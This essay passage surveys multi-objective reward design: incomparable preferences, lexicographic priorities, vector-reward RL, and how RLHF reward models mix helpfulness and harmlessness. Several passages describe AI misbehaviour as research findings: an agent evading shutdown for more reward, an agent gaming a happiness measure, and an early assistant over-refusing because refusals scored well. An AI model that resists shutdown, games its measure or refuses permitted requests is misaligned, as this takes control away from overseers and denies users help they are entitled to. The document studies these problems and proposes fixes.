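Chang accepts that neither A nor B is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they may still be comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par". She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo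 too. This gives her a reason to reserve "incomparable" for cases in which no positive relation holds, not even parity.

For a reward designer, the most important question is whether judges are ignorant of the right exchange rate, in which case better information could reveal it. If instead "better" is vague, or the responses are incomparable or on a par, no amount of information will yield an exact rate, so a designer who needs one has to choose it.

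### Without completeness, a set of utility functions

Completeness, the axiom that any two options are either ranked or tied, rules out preferential gaps. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but he found this one hard to accept even as an ideal.

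Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of expected utility theory that doesn't assume it. He looked for a single utility function u that respects whatever preferences a person does have. For two lotteries p and q,

$$p \succ q \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_p[u] > \mathbb{E}_q[u].$$

If p is better than q, then p has the higher expected utility. The converse can fail, because the person may have no preference between p and q even when their expected utilities differ.

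Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, made the arrow point both ways by using a set U of utility functions:

$$p \succsim q \;\Leftrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \;\text{ for every } u \in U$$

Here p ≿ q means that p is at least as good as q. If some utility functions in the set give p the higher expected utility and others give q the higher, then p and q are unranked. Dubra and colleagues proved that preferences have such a set if they satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity than usual, provided that the possible outcomes form a compact space, as any finite list of outcomes does.

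To apply this to the responses about sleeping pills, suppose a judge scores helpfulness and safety separately from 0 to 10. She thinks helpfulness should get between 40% and 60% of the weight, but has no view on where in that range. Each weight in the range gives one utility function. The total changes linearly with the weight, so checking the two ends is enough.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with 40% on helpfulness | Total with 60% on helpfulness |
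|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

A+ beats A at both ends of the range of weights, so the judge prefers A+. B beats both A and A+ at one end and loses to both at the other, so she has no preference between B and either of them. A large enough improvement to A would still make her prefer it to B. If A's helpfulness rose above 10, on an extended scale, A would beat B at every weight in the range.

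Response C is the most helpful of the four, so it is on the Pareto front, yet A and B both beat it at every weight in the range. Two options on the Pareto front can therefore still be comparable. Wang makes the same point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are on the Pareto front, since each offers something the other lacks, but the choice isn't hard. A weighted sum can't identify hard choices either, because it ranks or ties every pair. A set of utility functions can, and an agent that used one could ask a person whenever the functions disagreed, but Wang warns that many decisions leave no time to ask.

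A single weight of 50% would be a utility function of Aumann's kind. It agrees with every preference the judge has, and she never prefers another response to the one with the highest total. But it also ranks A+ above B, 6.25 to 6, and the totals don't distinguish that ranking from her real preferences. Dubra and colleagues make this objection to Aumann's approach in general in the 2002 draft of their paper. Their function identifies all the acceptable options, while his identifies one.

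A partial order can also settle some choices that look impossible. In a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare, a coin decides which of two incomparable outcomes a person gets. Let B+ be B with half a point more helpfulness. One gamble gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails, and the other gives B on heads and A on tails. The two results are incomparable whichever way the coin lands. But the first gamble averages 6.2 at one end of the judge's range and 6.3 at the other, while the second averages 6.0 at both, so the first is better, as Hare also concludes.

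### Without continuity, a list of priorities

Strict priority instead violates continuity, as with the taxi passenger who would accept no added risk of a crash for a faster ride. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner studied preferences that satisfy the other axioms but not continuity. With a finite number of outcomes, these preferences are equivalent to comparing options lexicographically by a list of utility functions, where each function matters only if all the earlier ones tie.

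If safety has strict priority over helpfulness, B ranks above A and A+ in the table, and C ranks last. B would still rank first if A's helpfulness rose to a million. A and A+ tie on safety, so helpfulness decides between them. Every pair has a definite ranking, so an agent with strict priorities never faces the judge's difficulty. But a strict priority is the most extreme answer to the question of how to trade safety against helpfulness, so a developer who has no view on that question shouldn't adopt one as a neutral default.

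Benavoli and colleagues recommend that an AI system give strict priority to obeying an instruction to shut down. In a weighted sum, a valuable enough task would outweigh obedience, and the system would earn more reward by evading the shutdown. If obedience comes first in a lexicographic order, no task can outweigh it, and the system can still pursue its tasks when nobody has told it to stop. They suggest that a developer's standing instructions could have the same priority over a user's requests.

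### Does every choice reveal an exchange rate?

An economist might object that gaps in a person's preferences disappear as soon as she has to act, because picking A over B shows that A is worth at least as much to her as B. Researchers often make this inference. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, for example, explains that in economic theory, a person who chooses A over B must value A more.

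Thornley replies that a person can choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. If the judge in the example has to pick, she might choose A over B one day and B over A+ the next. The first choice would imply that helpfulness has at least 50% of the weight, because A is 4 points more helpful and B is 4 points safer. The second would imply that it has at most 47%, because A+ is 4.5 points more helpful and 4 points less safe. No fixed weighting fits both choices. Neither conflicts with her actual preferences, although an economist could call one of the choices a mistake.

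The objection is right about fixed rules. Wang describes a study of how to allocate donated livers in the United States. One rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once someone sets the penalty, the rule decides every case and implies an exchange rate between urgency and distance. The researchers simulated hundreds of such rules, recorded the deaths, travel distances and regional inequality under each, and left policymakers to choose among the best. Self-driving cars choose routes through traffic by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other terms. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and according to Wang, nobody claims the weights represent a defensible ethical judgement.

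A trained chatbot is a rule in this sense. A researcher could estimate an exchange rate from its answers, but this wouldn't show that anyone had judged the rate to be right.

### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

Another objection is that incomplete preferences can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent has a Fabergé egg and can't rank it against the wedding album. It also can't rank the album against the same egg with a scratch. A trader makes three offers.

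1. The agent can swap the perfect egg for the album. It has no preference against this, so it may accept.
2. It can swap the album for the scratched egg. Again it has no preference against this, so it may accept.
3. It can pay a dollar to swap the scratched egg for the perfect one. It prefers the perfect egg, so it pays.

The agent now has its original egg and one dollar less, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness.

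Thornley points out that the agent's preferences don't force it to make the first two swaps. The agent can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After it gives up the perfect egg for the album, it refuses the scratched egg and keeps the album.

The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance and it can work out what it would do at each later step. For the rule to require this at the second step, the agent would have to reject an option because it was worse than one it had already given up, even though the only alternative was worse still. Every option at the second step would then be worse than the one it gave up at the first, and the agent would have foreseen this and stayed where it was. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024)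 accepts this reply and credits the philosopher Steve Petersen with a formal version of it.

The rule protects the agent only against ending up with something worse than what it gave up. If the trader offers the album for the egg, and then an egg plus a dollar for the album, an agent that declines the first swap misses out on a dollar. Under a broader rule that also covers this case, the agent compares the possible sequences of trades before it starts, and rules out any sequence if another's result is at least as good on every utility function in its set and better on at least one.

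Thornley's rule also requires memory, because an agent that sees only the current offer can't tell whether it once had the perfect egg. An observer who saw the agent only at the second step, where it refuses the scratched egg, might wrongly conclude that it prefers the album. The risk of exploitation is therefore a good argument against incomplete preferences only for an agent that can't remember or plan.

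### Do people use a common currency?

Psychologists disagree about whether people's choices rely on a single scale of value. Sripada (2026) argues in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that they usually do. Brain-imaging studies have found regions, mainly the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex, that respond more strongly the more a person can expect to gain. These regions respond to food, money, attractive faces and social rewards, and their activity predicts the rates at which people trade such goods. Sripada also argues that without a common scale, the brain would need to store a vast number of separate trade-offs and revise them whenever one good changed.

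Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people have no universal scale, only scales for particular purposes. In their example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The h-index measures how often other researchers cite someone's work. The university can tell who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher, but in their view there is no fact about whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

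Walasek and Brown think this explains why people are so inconsistent. For example, how much people will pay for relief from pain depends strongly on how much money they have available. Adding a third option to a choice can also reverse someone's preference between the first two. Such reversals are hard to explain if people use a fixed exchange rate, but they make sense if the context changes which purpose the person has in mind. In a thought experiment, Walasek and Brown expect the reversals to disappear if an experimenter tells people what to care about most, such as a phone's battery life.

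When several purposes matter, people can decide by the most important one, or count how many purposes each option wins on. Counting can produce cycles. Suppose the ranking is Ann, Ben, Carol for research; Ben, Carol, Ann for teaching; and Carol, Ann, Ben for administration. Ann then beats Ben on two of the three purposes, Ben beats Carol on two, and Carol beats Ann on two. Walasek and Brown connect this kind of inconsistency to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

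Sripada accepts that people use such shortcuts, but argues that they learn which one to use from how well each has worked, and that this learning needs a common scale. He also distinguishes his claim from the economists' axioms. He thinks the brain represents value and that value influences choice, so it can exist even in people whose choices are inconsistent.

Critics also objected that policy-gradient methods, which developers use to train chatbots, produce a policy that selects actions without calculating their value. Sripada replies that these methods still use a common currency during learning, because the total reward determines the size and direction of every update. That is true of the methods he describes, but their reward functions already give each aim a weight. A single number is therefore enough to train an agent, but the aims may have had no common measure before someone assigned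 the weights.

The evidence for a common currency is strongest for everyday goods such as food and money, and Sripada accepts that there may be exceptions elsewhere. Even if he is right about how people choose, that wouldn't show that they trade one good for another at the correct rates, or that two people use the same rates.

### One overall question, or several scores?

A 2024 argument about RLHF builds on Chang's distinction. Its premise is that helpfulness and harmfulness are incommensurable, so a response with a helpfulness of 3 and a harmfulness of 2 has no meaningful total. But people can still compare responses. If someone asks how to build a bomb, refusing is better for humanity than explaining. According to the argument, developers therefore shouldn't train separate reward models for helpfulness and harm and combine the scores. They should ask raters one overall question, such as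 which response is better for humanity, and train one reward model on the answers. The prediction is that separate scores, though they do well on current tests, will fail in new situations, where the designers haven't anticipated the trade-off.

One respondent doubted that any major developer scored the two separately and combined them by a formula that ignored context. The respondent suggested that Anthropic trained on a mixture of specialised data, from which a model could learn a trade-off that varied with the situation. The respondent also pointed out that developers would love to train on what benefits humanity, but can collect only raters' opinions.

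Separate reward models do exist. DeepSeek, for example, trained two for R1. The argument about fixed weights has some merit, since the right balance for a question about bombs may be wrong for a question about sleeping pills. Asking raters a single overall question lets them judge each case as a whole.

However, the exchange rate between the rewards remains. Raters now set it case by case, probably without being able to state it. The reward model then learns one score per response, so it will rank responses that the raters found incomparable. Developers could preserve some of that information by letting raters answer "neither" and recording it separately from "equally good". To tell the two apart, they could improve one response slightly and ask again, since a rater who had found the responses equally good should now prefer the improved one.

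## How can an agent act on several rewards without adding them up?

An agent can keep its rewards separate throughout training, but it still has to choose between actions. It therefore needs a way to settle trade-offs between rewards without adding them up, such as a vote, an order of priority, a minimum level for a reward, or a choice that a person makes later.

### A decision process with vector rewards

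Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward function. In a multi-objective Markov decision process, the reward function returns a vector at each step, with one number per objective. The return and a policy's expected return are then vectors too. They give only a partial order of policies, because one policy can have a higher expected return than another on one objective and a lower one on a different objective.

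*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mining company choosing a site. If the north site yields 10 tonnes of iron a week, the south site 10 tonnes of copper, and the middle site 4 tonnes of each, the three policies are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). As with the delivery robot's balanced route, no weights make the middle site the best choice. When the weights sum to one, the middle site always totals 4, and the better of the other two totals at least 5.

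### Average outcomes and single outcomes

Now suppose the company makes an alloy, and each order takes a tonne of iron and a tonne of copper. The number of orders it can fill is the smaller of the two amounts. The company could also toss a coin each week to choose between north and south, which yields (5, 5) on average.

| Policy | Average yield | Orders filled from the average yield | Average orders filled per week |
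|---|---|---|---|
| North | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| South | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is best if the company can store metal, because it fills about 5 orders a week in the long run. Without storage it fills none, because one metal is missing every week. If G is the vector return and u is the rule that turns it into a number, the third column is u(E[G]) and the fourth is E[u(G)]. The two are always equal when u is a weighted sum.

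The value of the average outcome is the right measure when outcomes accumulate or cancel out over many runs. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed. A patient goes through a course of treatment only once, so the average value of single outcomes is the better measure for her.

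The rule can also apply to each step. Hitting an obstacle hard once can injure a car's passengers in a way that many light bumps don't, so it makes sense to score each impact separately.

Mertens and colleagues tested all three timescales in a simulated firm that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks every day for a month. The dose depends on the task and the worker's skill, and harm rises steeply around 25 units a day or 400 a month. When the rule applied to each day, the agent kept workers on the tasks that suited their skill. The most skilled worker got about 17.5 units a day, which is under the daily limit but adds up to 525 in a month. When the rule applied to the monthly total, the agent rotated the workers so that all three ended near 400, although some days went over the daily limit. When the rule applied to the long-run average, the agent protected the two more skilled workers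 and let the third come to harm.

The researchers then multiplied the three scores together, and the agent sacrificed the third worker even more. This was partly because each score was a sum over the three workers, so two safe workers could make up for one who wasn't. The experiment also used a different algorithm for each timescale, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms, and each algorithm had only three training runs.

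Rules like "take the smaller amount" also make training harder, because the best next action can depend on the reward collected so far. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent's score is the smaller of its two totals, and its last action can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), the first action is better, giving a score of 7 instead of 3. If it has (5, 0), the second is better, giving 5 instead of 4. Including the running totals in the state solves this, but can make the number of states very large.

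### Equal votes

Rewards from different people may not be comparable in size. Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes for residents, who reward it by turning a dial. A resident who gives rewards twice as large shouldn't get twice the control. But each resident's own rewards still show which programmes that resident prefers.

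Shelton gives each source of reward the same number of votes to spread across situations. The agent's action probabilities in each situation are the average of the votes cast there. An algorithm estimates from experience which actions earn the most reward from each source, and in which situations the choice of action affects that reward most, then assigns the source's votes accordingly. It adjusts the votes until changing one source's votes alone could not increase the reward from that source, a state game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

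In one test, two loops met at a junction, and each source rewarded the agent for completing a different loop. An agent that maximises the sum of the rewards can circle one loop forever, which leaves the other source with nothing. When the sources voted instead, both used most of their votes at the junction, where they disagreed. Each time the agent reached the junction, it picked a loop at random and completed it quickly. When one source left, the agent could switch to the other's preferred policy without more training.

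This is the mining company's coin toss, and it works because the agent passes the junction many times. The equal budgets, which replace the exchange rate, are easy to justify for residents of one house. They are harder to justify for objectives such as safety and speed, which a designer may not want to count equally. The method also assumes that each source has a single ideal policy, and Shelton notes that a better model is needed when several policies would suit a source equally well.

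### Priorities and thresholds

In 1998, Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari published an early method for ranked objectives in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, someone may steal the other, so it guards both and starves. Their solution is to count food only up to the amount the animal needs to survive, and then to compare policies by how many plates are stolen. With made-up numbers and a need for 2 meals, the comparison looks like this:

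| Policy | Meals eaten | Meals counted | Plates stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat whenever possible | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Eat a little, then guard | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Always guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two policies tie on food, so the number of stolen plates decides between them. The animal therefore eats a little and then guards. Without the cap, eating whenever possible would win on food alone. Gabor and colleagues point out that a lower-ranked objective is useful only if several policies tie for best on the higher one. When returns are averages over many random events, exact ties are rare, so under strict priority the second objective almost never affects the choice.

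The threshold replaces the exchange rate, and it can be too low or too high. If the cap were 0 meals, the animal would starve. If it were 6, no policy would reach it, so stolen plates would again be ignored.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a tolerance instead of a fixed threshold. Their agent learns a separate table of action values Q for each reward. To choose an action, it keeps those whose value for the top reward is within the tolerance τ of the best, then applies the same filter to the survivors for the next reward, and so on. Suppose a robot carrying hot coffee has these estimates:

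| Action | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9.0 | 2 |
| Walk | 8.9 | 7 |
| Run | 6.0 | 10 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, both waiting and walking pass the safety filter, and the robot walks because walking is faster. With a tolerance of 0.05 it never moves, and with a tolerance of 3 it runs. The tolerance sets how much safety the robot may give up for speed, so it is a limited exchange rate between the two.

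After each step, the agent updates the value for reward i with learning rate α:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

This is ordinary Q-learning except for Δᵢ(s′), the set of actions in the new state that have passed the filters for all higher-priority rewards. Suppose an action earns a speed reward of 1 and leads to the state in the table, where the best speed value permitted with a tolerance of 0.2 is 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.5 and an old estimate of 4, the new estimate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 7) = 5.65. Ordinary Q-learning would use the value of 10 for running and get 7, even though the robot will never run in that state.

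Skalse and colleagues prove that the method finds a lexicographically best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance τ is smaller than any gap between two actions' true values. That gap is usually unknown in advance. With a larger tolerance, the agent may give up as much as τ at every step, so its loss on the top reward can reach τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If τ is 0.2 and γ is 0.99, the loss can reach 20.

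They also adapted policy-gradient methods to raise the second reward while holding the first near the best level it has reached. Each update still uses a weighted sum, but the algorithm enforces the priority by increasing the first reward's weight whenever that reward drops too far.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid containing unsafe squares and had a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. The Q-learning version was the safest agent tested, but it earned no reward. Giving safety strict priority allows this, because any route near unsafe squares carries some risk. The policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two rival methods and earned the most reward.

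In another test, the agents had to drive a car across a busy junction. None learned to crash less often than an agent acting at random, but they still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. A designer who gave safety strict priority might prefer that a car stay parked if it can't drive safely.

The main advantage of strict priorities over a fixed constraint is that the designer can ask for the safest possible policy without knowing how safe that is. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that, when preferences don't depend on the past, strict priorities always allow an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting point. Problems with a constraint on an average don't guarantee such a policy.

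Recent work tries to avoid hand-set thresholds. *LPPG-RL* (2025) argues that earlier methods either must check every action, which is impossible when actions are continuous, or need thresholds tuned to the scale of each reward. It uses projection, which removes the part of an update that would reduce a higher-priority reward. For example, suppose safety improves only when a parameter b rises. If the update for speed would raise another parameter a by 3 and lower b by 1, projection keeps the change to a and drops the change to b. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which discusses agents that follow explicit norms, prefers strict priority because the choice of a threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

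### What a set of limits can express

Thresholds also explain why vector rewards can express more than scalar ones. In the earlier example of the two rooms, Alice wants Bob to press a different colour in each room, and no scalar Markov reward makes both ways of doing this better than the rest. Miura solves the problem with two rewards and a minimum for each. Pressing blue earns (1, −1) and pressing red earns (0, 0). With a discount factor of 0.9, the policies have these returns:

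| Policy | First reward (at least 2) | Second reward (at least −8) | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 0 | 0 | No |
| Red, then blue | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Blue, then red | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Always blue | 10 | −10 | No |

The two minimums together require some blue but not too much. Miura's general result about sets of deterministic policies relies on limits like these.

The result doesn't extend to policies that act at random. If Bob tosses a coin at each button, his returns are 5 and −5, so he satisfies both limits even though he often presses the same colour twice. No limits on average returns can exclude him and still accept both of Alice's policies, because he presses each colour in each room as often as an even mixture of the two would. The number of limits can also be large. Miura's proof allows one for each unacceptable policy, and ten rooms with two buttons each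 have 1,024 deterministic policies, though one limit can often exclude many unacceptable policies.

### Raising the worst-off objective

Another rule is to maximise whichever objective has the lowest expected return. This seems to need no weights, but a standard result in game theory brings them back. If the agent may mix its policies at random, then

$$\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi) = \min_w \max_\pi \sum_i w_i\,J_i(\pi),$$

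where Jᵢ is the expected return on objective i and the weights w are never negative and sum to one. For the mining company, the best weighted total is the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w). It is lowest at w = 0.5, where it equals 5, the value of the coin toss. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns this idea into a learning algorithm that alternates between updating the agent's values and updating the weights, and tests it on traffic signals.

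The designer no longer chooses the weights, but the rule still compares one objective's value with another's, so the choice of units affects the result. If the company counts copper in units of ten tonnes, the south site yields (0, 1) and the middle site (4, 0.4). The best mixture then uses the south site in ten weeks out of eleven, although the sites haven't changed. The rule also depends only on the lowest number, so it ranks (5.1, 5.1) above (5, 100).

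Nash social welfare avoids the problem with units. It multiplies the objectives together and takes the appropriate root, so a change of units multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. It trades objectives off in proportion, so with two objectives, doubling one makes up for halving the other. Each objective needs a meaningful zero, because a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2022) adapted Q-learning to maximize Nash social welfare, and achieved higher welfare than weighted sums or mixtures of the policies they produce. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extended such training to fixed datasets, where the agent can't try new actions, without a search over weights. *AETDICE* (2026) also learns from fixed data, and covers both the value of average outcomes and the average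 value of individual outcomes.

### Leaving the choice to a person

A designer can also train many policies and let someone choose between them later. Roijers and colleagues describe a city that wants short journeys and low pollution, and has to buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. The city can compute a set of policies in advance that includes a best one for every price, then use the one that fits each day's price. In a harder case, a new train line would spoil a view, and nobody can say what the view is worth. People may still be able to choose between actual plans, which is often easier than setting weights for hypothetical trade-offs.

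How many policies the set needs depends on how people will choose among them. The mining company needs only north and south if it will use a weighted sum, or if only average outcomes matter and it can toss a coin between the two, since the coin toss yields more of both metals on average than the middle site. Random choice is unacceptable in some settings, such as when a doctor chooses a patient's treatment. If it is ruled out and the final rule might not be a weighted sum, the set has to cover the whole Pareto front, including the middle site.

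*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) argues for keeping rewards separate, because engineers who tune a scalar reward until the behaviour looks acceptable are guessing at trade-offs that a government or a patient should decide. They may also miss better policies. For example, researchers got acceptable results when they trained a clutch controller with a single reward, but a later study found better policies by trying several ways of combining speed and smoothness.

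Separate values also make mistakes easier to diagnose. If a robot breaks a vase, a single value can only show that the robot rated swerving as worse. Separate values might show that the robot expected swerving to save the vase but raise the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave it too much weight.

The main drawback is that the set tends to grow quickly with the number of objectives. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) reduces the set by keeping only policies that spread benefits fairly, and tests this on transport planning in Xi'an and Amsterdam. Under its basic criterion, a policy that scores 5 on each of two objectives beats one that scores 8 and 2, because the total is the same and the gap is smaller.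 This again assumes that the objectives share a scale, which is reasonable when they measure the same benefit to different groups of people. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) trains one policy that takes the user's preference as an input, so there is no need to store many policies. Some steerable language models work in a similar way.

Choosing later also requires someone with the time and authority to choose, and a committee may disagree about the plans as much as it would have about the weights.

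### Is it safer to keep objectives apart?

In an essay on AI safety, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that giving an agent separate objectives can make it harder for the agent to exploit a flaw in any one measure. An agent that pursues only a measure of human happiness might confine people in a comfortable cage. If it also has to protect their autonomy, that plan scores badly on autonomy.

The protection depends on how the agent combines the objectives, since in a weighted sum a large enough gain in happiness could outweigh a loss of autonomy. Smith and colleagues prefer a formula in which gains count for progressively less as they grow, while losses count for exponentially more. In a toy problem about carrying bottles without breaking them, an agent with a flexible trade-off of this kind learned faster than one that had to reach a safety threshold first. Smith and colleagues acknowledge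 that one objective can dominate if the scales are badly matched, and that an agent with many cautious objectives might never act. An agent whose objectives conflict strongly might also have an incentive to remove some of them.

A commenter asked whether this was just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective, since a formula eventually turns the vector into one number. The researchers replied that their agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines them only when it chooses an action. The example of the delivery robot's two customers shows that the commenter is right about a fixed formula that scores each finished run, but not about a rule that applies to averages over many runs. The commenter also noted that a vector has advantages, because people can inspect it and can change the formula while the agent is running.

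Scalar methods are simpler, and a designer who knows the right weights has little reason to stop using a scalar reward. Even then, recording the rewards separately can help. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) trained simulated robots whose reward combined terms such as progress and control costs. They stored each term, and for about half of the training updates they recalculated the total with different weights, which they also gave to the agent as an input. Across 23 tasks, performance under the original weights improved by about 10%, with no extra experience. Every update still used a single total reward, so the gain came from learning about several trade-offs from the same data.

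## What does a single human-preference reward model already combine?

A reward model trained on the question "which response is better?" gives each response a single score that already combines several objectives. Keeping those objectives separate would require one score for each. The raters have already traded safety against usefulness and accuracy against tone, each in their own way, and training has merged the choices of raters who disagree. A developer who later gives this score a weight is therefore weighting all of these objectives together, in proportions that perhaps nobody chose.

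### Anthropic's helpful and harmless training

In an early example, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected two separate sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

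A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, since a refusal is often both the less harmful response and the less helpful one. The researchers therefore trained one reward model on both sets together. The balance between the two objectives depended on how many comparisons of each kind the training data contained.

The mix mattered less for large models. In one test, the researchers multiplied the harmlessness part of the loss by a weight. Raising this weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). They suggest that a reward model may learn to recognise the kind of request and apply the matching standard. A model that does this well rarely has to trade one objective against the other.

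The choice of prompts in the reinforcement learning stage also affected the balance. Early versions of the assistant told users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because a model can get a very good harmlessness score just by refusing, while helpfulness is harder to learn. Because the workers had picked the more harmful response each time, the data also contained little guidance on what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

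The data combined different people's judgments as well as different criteria. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, while random guessing would give 50%. The team dropped comparisons where the worker's preference was the weakest possible and counted the rest equally, regardless of how strong the preference was.

### What a mixed reward model loses

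In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used Anthropic's data set, known as HH-RLHF, to measure what a reward model loses by learning both objectives. They trained six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family, on the helpfulness data alone, the harmlessness data alone, and both together. They used three random starts for each combination, which made 54 reward models. They then tested whether the models scored good responses above bad ones on tasks from three public benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy on some of the two-way choices, where guessing would get 50%.

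| Task | Harmless only | Helpful only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 96% | 0% | 42% |
| Refuse offensive requests | 99% | 19% | 87% |
| XSTest: requests to refuse | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| XSTest: harmless requests that sound alarming | 6% | 91% | 64% |
| AlpacaEval (hard): follow instructions | 16% | 96% | 94% |
| LLMBar: reject a plausible answer to a similar request | 74% | 23% | 21% |

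The mixed models did worse than the single-objective models mainly on harmlessness. Across all the harmlessness tasks, the harmless-only models averaged about 71% and the mixed ones 61%. On the helpfulness tasks, the helpful-only models averaged 51% and the mixed ones 50%.

But the specialised models are a misleading standard, because they often succeed by favouring the same kind of response whatever the request. On XSTest, the harmless-only models nearly always score a refusal higher, and the helpful-only models nearly always score an answer higher. Averaged over the two kinds of XSTest request, each type's accuracy is a little over 50%, compared with 75% for the mixed models. The harmless-only models may do well on LLMBar for a similar reason. On AlpacaEval they score the worse response higher 84% of the time, so they may be giving low scores to responses that look helpful.

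The same problem affects a measure that Tanwar and Atanasova call retention. It is the percentage of items the mixed model gets right, counting only items that at least one specialised model gets right. Retention averaged 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. If one specialised model always prefers refusals and the other always prefers answers, one or the other gets each item right, so only a perfect mixed model could reach 100% retention.

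Model size made a large difference in the SmolLM2 family. Mixing the data lowered average accuracy on harmlessness tasks from 69% to 51% for the smallest model (135 million parameters), but only from 72.5% to 72.1% for the largest (1.7 billion). The GPT-2 models lost between 9 and 13 points, with no clear trend with size. Even the largest of these models is much smaller than Anthropic's in 2022, so the loss may be small in the reward models that labs use now.

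#### Neurons that serve both objectives

For each objective, Tanwar and Atanasova also picked the 10% of neurons that were most active on its data and set their output to zero. The harmless-only models lost an average of 12 points on harmlessness tasks and improved slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpful-only models lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. The researchers conclude that these neurons promote one behaviour and often suppress the other.

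Noise could explain part of this. Removing the neurons also pushed the scores closer together, and a model that is wrong 90% of the time will improve if its choices become more random. But randomness can't raise accuracy above 50% on a two-way choice. In the harmless-only GPT-2 medium models, accuracy on XSTest's requests that sound alarming but are harmless rose from 6% to 71%, so at least in that case the neurons were suppressing helpful behaviour.

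The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. In the mixed models, zeroing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons linked to only one objective lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

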